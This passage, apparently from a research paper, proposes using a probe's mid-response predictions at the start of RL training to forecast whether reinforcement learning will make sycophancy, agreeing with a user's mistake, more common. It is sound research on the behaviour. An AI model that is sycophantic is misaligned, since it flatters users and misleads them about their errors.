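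A starting frequency would still not show whether RL will make a behaviour more or less common. To forecast this for sycophancy, researchers could record the probe's prediction partway through each of a group of attempts at step 0, then check whether the attempts that looked more likely to end in agreement with a user's mistake earned more reward. Comparing the result with the model's behaviour after RL would show whether predictions made partway through a response can also help predict the effects of training.
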